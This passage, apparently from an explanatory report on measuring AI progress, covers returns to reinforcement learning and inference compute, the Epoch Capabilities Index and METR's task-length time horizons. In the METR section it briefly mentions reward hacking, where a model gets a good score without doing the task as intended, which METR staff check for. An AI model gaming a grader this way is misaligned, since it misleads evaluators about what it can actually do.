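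To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, then continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the predicted curve closely. This is good evidence for predictions over a doubling of compute, but a doubling is a short distance on a logarithmic axis.

The ceiling in the formula applies to one model, one set of training problems and one method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other popular techniques mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A method that looks better in a small experiment may therefore do worse in a large one.

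Other researchers fit a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this line with the S-curve by training one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. Over the first 200 training steps, both curves fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

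These experiments also raise the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose its better methods more often. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, training improved the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once, especially in mathematics. On one planning task that the original model rarely managed, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%. So extra training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves, and it is impossible to tell which from the single-attempt score alone.

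In commercial models, reinforcement learning appears to have been a much less efficient use of compute than inference. Ord compares the slopes of the two o1 charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. Data from o3, o1's successor, fit this estimate, as its score rose from 26% to 88% when training compute increased 10,000-fold.

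Ord combines this ratio with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining. On these figures, matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

Developers could accept such poor returns because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as xAI indicated they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that developers had nearly exhausted the gains they could get from reinforcement learning with little extra compute.

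Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that increasing inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do, but argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The figure comes from a few points on charts for early reasoning models, made when OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' method has more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though they tested it at much smaller scales. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference, so there is no exchange rate between the two for those tasks. Ord's estimate is therefore best read as a description of o1 and o3. The argument about the tiny base does not depend on his estimate, because any input that starts at 1% of the budget becomes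 expensive after two or three tenfold increases.

### Returns to inference compute

A developer or user can use more compute at inference by letting a model reason for longer, take more steps with tools or make more attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this helps over an unusually wide range of budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI millions of tokens per task, counting both tokens read and tokens written. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

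The table lists the average gain when the budget rose from the top of testers' usual range to AISI's limit. The last column converts this into a gain per tenfold increase, assuming that scores rise with the logarithm of the budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Gain in score (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9 |
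| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 78× | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain from a tenfold increase in compute differs by a factor of about a hundred between the top and bottom rows. TerminalBench's measured gain is tiny, but its budget also grew very little. These estimates are rough because FrontierMath's average combines models with very different results and comes from only 12 problems, while the TerminalBench figure is extrapolated from a much smaller increase.

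Feedback accounts for some of the variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

AISI reports that in its tests of hacking skill, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This resembles the scaling paradox, but returns do not diminish when measured by task length. In the same institute's data, the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled human, so ten times more compute lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long. The two results are compatible if the tasks in a test are spread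 evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, because each tenfold increase in budget then brings another equal share of them within reach.

A larger budget helps only with tasks that a model can do in principle, and newer models can do more of them. In AISI's tests, newer models solved harder tasks at large budgets, and did so more reliably. They did not always need fewer tokens, and their efficiency did not clearly improve on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the difference between old and new models.

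Evidence from open-ended research is less encouraging. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an experiment in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems direct experiments, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 a set-up that cost 53% more than its highest normal setting. The model's efficiency in using compute for experiments rose by an estimated 38%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

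*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers one explanation for such plateaus. It studied agents tasked with improving other language models, comparing a basic agent with one that drew on past experience and used 1.8 to 9.2 times more tokens. The extra tokens led to notable gains on school mathematics and simple programming, mostly early in the run, but soon stopped helping on competition mathematics. The agents had used them to refine their initial strategy, but the harder task required a different one.

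## What do scores combined across many benchmarks show?

Studies of the returns to compute usually measure them on one benchmark at a time. One benchmark is enough to compare similar models, but it cannot show a trend over many years because it separates models only over a narrow range of ability. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. A leading example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

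### Why one benchmark is not enough

Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. The floor can be higher than zero, since random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also put the ceiling below 100%.

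Models' scores on a benchmark can now rise from near the bottom to near the top within a year. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. OpenAI then reported 98% for its own new model in *GPT-6 Astra*. Progress on this benchmark seems to surge during 2026 and then stop, but scores that follow an S-shaped curve show this pattern even when ability rises steadily.

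Leaked questions can also inflate scores. Once a benchmark's tasks and solutions are online, they can end up in a model's training text, and the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. New questions make the score more trustworthy, but it can't be compared with older models' scores unless someone tests those models on the new version too.

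### From test scores to a capability score

Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit exams of different difficulty. Examiners solve it with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions from the same results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI, and Epoch AI built the ECI on their method. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question with partial credit, because developers often publish only a model's average score. The formula is

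score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point.
- σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

For a test with a slope of 1, the formula can be rearranged to give the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty as C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). A model that scores 88% is ln(0.88/0.12), or about two units, above the test's difficulty. One that scores 27% is ln(0.27/0.73), or about one unit, below it. The two models are about three units apart in capability.

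The same arithmetic can connect models that have no useful test in common. If we set this test's difficulty to 0, the better model has a capability of 2. If that model scores 27% on a harder test with the same slope, the harder test has a difficulty of 3. A newer model that scores 88% on the harder test then has a capability of 5.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy test (difficulty 0) | Score on the hard test (difficulty 3) |
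|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1 | 27% | 2% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Late | 5 | 99% | 88% |

The easy test alone could not have placed the late model on the scale. A model one unit better would score only half a percentage point higher on that test, but about seven points higher on the hard one. The middle model links the two tests because it scores well away from 0% and 100% on both.

The slope matters as much as the difficulty. If α were 2 instead of 1, a model scoring 88% would be only one unit above the test's difficulty. A steep benchmark separates similar models well but saturates quickly. FrontierMath tier 4 appears to be very steep, since Claude Fable 5 is only about 12 ECI points above Claude Opus 4.5 but scores 88%, compared with below 10% for Opus 4.5.

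Nobody knows these values in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all at once from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A mild penalty kept the values from becoming extreme. The program did not use the models' release dates or the amount of compute they took, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

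Epoch AI changed the fitting method in November 2026, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A Bayesian model calculates how probable each possible value is, which allows direct comparisons between AI models. Epoch AI now estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

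### What a point on the index means

The scores do not determine where the scale's zero is or how large its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty keeps the gaps between them the same, so the predicted scores do not change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

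For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, applies the same approach to its individual tasks but uses a different scale, with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 at 0.

Percentage changes are therefore meaningless, as they are for degrees Celsius. A rise from 150 to 174 on the ECI is a gain of 16%, but the same rise is about 38% on the paper's scale. Comparisons of differences are easier to defend. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true only if the logistic curve correctly describes how scores rise with capability, since a different curve would space the models differently.

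A difference of 10 points also has no obvious practical meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off that lets Epoch AI combine many kinds of benchmark, because it does not tie the index to anything outside them. The scores can still be compared with outside measures afterwards. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

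### The trend from 2021 to late 2026

To measure progress at the frontier, researchers usually look only at models that set a new record when they came out. On this basis, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 ECI points a year, or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. (They also combined the scores with data on training compute to estimate how fast methods were improving.)

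A single average hides a change in pace. Epoch AI studied 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It fitted two straight lines that met at a break and tested 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit was 8 April 2024.

| Period | Growth in the best score, points per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| After April 2024 | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |

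The two lines explain about 97% of the variation in the record scores, so progress was close to linear on each side of the break. This good fit does not rule out a smooth curve. The date of the break is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with the pace rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. Their result adds little independent support because both analyses use much of the same data.

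The early rate depends heavily on a few old models. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 104 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 119 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022, but the 90% intervals for these scores are 27 and 18 points wide. A newer Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, leaves out everything before 2023 and divides the models by type instead of by date. In this analysis, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. The recent rate is similar in both analyses, but it is less than twice the older rate in the first and more than twice the older rate in the second.

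The next table compares some of the record-setting reasoning models with the straight line Epoch AI fitted to them. The line is based on models released up to June 2026, so its last two values are extrapolations.

| Model | Release | ECI | Value of the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
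| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

Until June 2026, the records stayed within about two points of the line. Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above it, or about five months of progress at the usual rate. The slower trend that Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, if extended, would reach this level of capability around the middle of 2027.

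This may be the start of a faster trend, but there is still little evidence for one. Epoch AI calls the jump notable but "just one data point". Its trend line gave a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for a new record in early November, so the score is at the upper edge of that range. Even if the trend had not changed, about one record in 20 would land above the range by chance. Epoch AI also fitted the line before it changed its method, which could account for a point or so of the gap.

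### How soon would a doubling of the pace show?

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the work of AI research. Ho and colleagues used a simulation to test how quickly their method would detect such a change. They simulated models whose capability rose along a straight line that suddenly became steeper, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then generated noisy test scores from both. They estimated capability from the scores alone and fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

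With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all the models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

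The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated models did not accelerate at all, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose an observer uses it in 100 periods, ten of which contain a real doubling, and it detects all ten. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations to examine more closely, and suggest that better statistical methods could make it more reliable.

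In the real data, the April 2024 break was an acceleration of 1.95 times, just below the method's twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged it. If the high scores of autumn 2026 mark another doubling, the simulations suggest the index should start to show it around the turn of the year.

### Sparse data

The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the 6,802 possible scores and about seven per model. Testers rarely run new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones, so the missing scores are not random, and comparisons across several years depend on a few tests that both older and newer models have taken. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which built a similar index to study the prices of AI services, found only ten benchmarks that linked its two eras and still distinguished between recent models.

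Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model and keeps old, saturated benchmarks in the data so that the series reaches further back. In its study going back to 2021, it required only three scores for the oldest models. Some of the resulting estimates are too uncertain to be of much use. Meta's OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, scored 50 with a 90% interval from 10 to 119, which runs from far below the other models to the level of GPT-3.5.

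Data are also thin at the top of the scale. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores contain little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Perfect scores are also a problem, because in the formula no finite capability produces a score of exactly 100%. A method that converts scores back into capability therefore has to replace 100% with something slightly lower. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and replacing it with 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects Epoch AI's new version of the ECI. Combining benchmarks solves the problem of saturation only while some of them remain difficult for the best models, and GPT-6 Astra's 98%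 on the hardest part of FrontierMath suggests that such benchmarks are becoming scarce.

All the scores are fitted together, so new data can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in an early analysis and 169 by November. Three points is two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so a record-setting model's distance from the trend line may change considerably in the weeks after its release.

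### Coding, mathematics and the single number

The index covers what researchers have chosen to test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts its benchmarks into coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. Of the five benchmarks in the study that Epoch AI ran itself, three tested mathematics, one science and one programming.

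Nobody sets the weight of each field deliberately. If someone split a mathematics benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the original method would count them as two benchmarks and give mathematics more weight, although the questions would be the same. Fields where automatically graded tests are easy to write therefore tend to influence the index more. This may also affect the trend. Developers can use automatic grading for reinforcement learning too, so models may have improved fastest in the fields with more weight.

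A single score also hides differences in what models do well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering when Astra was new. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general capability and called it "Claudiness", because Claude models tended to be strong at programming but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images.

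Still, the formula, which rates each model with a single number, explained on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index made from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The ranking therefore does not depend much on which tests Epoch AI picked.

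This agreement is weaker evidence that the index tracks usefulness in real work, because the two sets of benchmarks can share the same faults. Most consist of short, clearly defined tasks, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. If tuning has become more common over time, it also explains part of the rise in scores.

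## What does the length of tasks that AI can finish show?

METR's time horizon measures the tasks a model can do by how many hours they take a skilled human, which gives it a practical meaning that a point on the ECI lacks. METR's chart of these horizons has persuaded many people that AI is improving exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law.

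### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The January 2026 version has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model might have to look up a fact, write a function or train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The tasks in the original collection took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

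METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR averages the times of those who succeed using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by ratios. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies mostly on experts' estimates.

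Next, METR gives each model a scaffold and runs it six times on every task, with a limit on time and tokens. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- P is the probability that the model completes the task.
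- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic curve, as in the formula behind the ECI.

When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero, so P is 50%. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to finish it, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from the models' scores.

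Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, since log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2, so the model's chance of completing it is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. The same formula gives the 80% horizon, the length of task that the model completes four times out of five. The logistic curve reaches 80% at ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes.

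METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they depend on the same two numbers, h and β, so they are not a separate measurement. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves at long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the fitted curve. If h rose from four hours to five and β fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the 80% horizon would drop from 48 minutes to 35, even if the model did no worse on short tasks. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

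The hours in a four-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The person is assumed to be new to the project, as a freelancer would be, because the tasks require no knowledge of a particular company or its code. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their usual job. A model also can't reach a long horizon by repeating short tasks, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

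### Why success falls with length

Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation for why models fail more often at longer tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of success then halves every time the task grows by a fixed length, much as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is the model's half-life. The table compares this constant-failure-rate model with METR's curve for a horizon of four hours.

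| Time the task takes a person | Success on METR's curve (β = 0.6) | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The two curves are close for short tasks but far apart for long ones. Ord's formula has no adjustable slope, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is always about a third of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, those are 77 minutes and three and a half minutes.

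Both formulas fit reasonably well in practice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared them on a collection of mathematical programming problems and found that both formulas ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper describes METR's logistic curve as a convenient summary, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. Ord's formula offers such an account by tying the horizon to a rate of error. Halving a low hourly failure rate roughly doubles the horizon. Under this formula, a model with a one-hour horizon has an hourly failure rate of 50%, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a rate of about 2.5%.

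However, models do not seem to fail at random. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds the same pattern in METR's data as a whole. If attempts were independent, METR's curve would predict that the attempts all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts, but this happens in 83% of them.

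In a more plausible version of Ord's account, a longer task has more parts, and each part may require something the model cannot do. Success still falls with length on average, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries, so failure rates vary between tasks of the same length. Average success therefore falls more slowly than it would at a single constant failure rate, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from tasks with low failure rates.

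### From seconds to more than a day

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024, perhaps a doubling every four months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

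In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and remeasured 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives four of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks | Confidence interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
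| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The revision lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', which made growth look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new collection better overall. Still, the models had not changed, so the measured pace depends on which tasks the testers choose.

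| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6× |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6× |
| Revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 7× |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | Not given | 10× |
| Revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | Not given | 17× |

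(METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which is why the first row shows slightly more than 3.3-fold growth.)

Models soon came close to saturating the revised tasks too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

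Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every few months, even these tasks could become too easy to measure the models' limits within a year.

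In November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days.

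Two years of growth would raise a one-hour horizon to about 11 hours at the original rate of 3.3-fold a year, and to 100 hours at the new tenfold rate. But most of this speedup had already appeared in January. Tenfold yearly growth means doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That lies within METR's January interval for models released since 2023 and is longer than its estimate for models released since 2024. The November result therefore shows that fast growth continued on harder tasks, but it is not evidence of further acceleration.

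The endpoints give a similar rate. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two measurements used different collections of tasks. If the new tasks were hard enough to halve the same model's measured horizon, the true doubling time would be about 3.5 months.

Growth has also not yet slowed as some observers expected. *METR time horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The November doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown, although a trend fitted over a long period would be slow to show a recent one.

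### How far the numbers can be trusted

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If people take twice as long on the tasks as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without becoming steeper. METR treats the human times as exact, although some come from a few attempts and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in these times affect the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

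The horizons themselves moved much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one skilled person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size could put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, officially five hours and 20 minutes, anywhere between about two and 12 hours. METR also ignores failed human attempts, but if one person finishes a task in an hour and three others give up, the task is probably harder than a typical one-hour task. Taking such failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

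One possible error could also affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have. METR would then have underestimated the length of the longest tasks and the horizons of the newest models, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

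The choice of curve matters most for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR estimates that the choice of tasks adds uncertainty of about a factor of two in either direction. It had also recently corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

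*How to game the METR plot* gives an example of how a few tasks can distort the curve. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model completed almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. According to the essay, only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered for the leading models in 2025, and they were on topics that developers train their models on. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably by training it on a narrow set of skills.

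METR may still be able to tell models apart despite the wide intervals. In a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the chart, one researcher points out that much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all the models share. If the tasks happen to be too easy, every model scores too high, but the better one still comes out ahead. The researcher accepts that METR had too few long tasks and that its collection could no longer measure Claude Opus 4.6 accurately.

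A deeper problem is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which is not always true. In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight line that this assumption implies with a curve whose shape could vary to fit the data. To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families (groups of related tasks), fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results they had left out. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be conclusive.

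One analysis found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty stays close to METR's straight line. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the researchers' corrected horizons did. METR's straight line leaves out the flat stretch, so its horizons rise steadily with ability where the corrected ones jump. The published horizons may therefore measure relative ability on these tasks well but misstate the length of task that some models complete half the time.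 The errors are largest for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those in METR's collection at the time. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, one day and one week of human work, horizons could rise sharply after a small improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall even if the models kept improving as fast as before.

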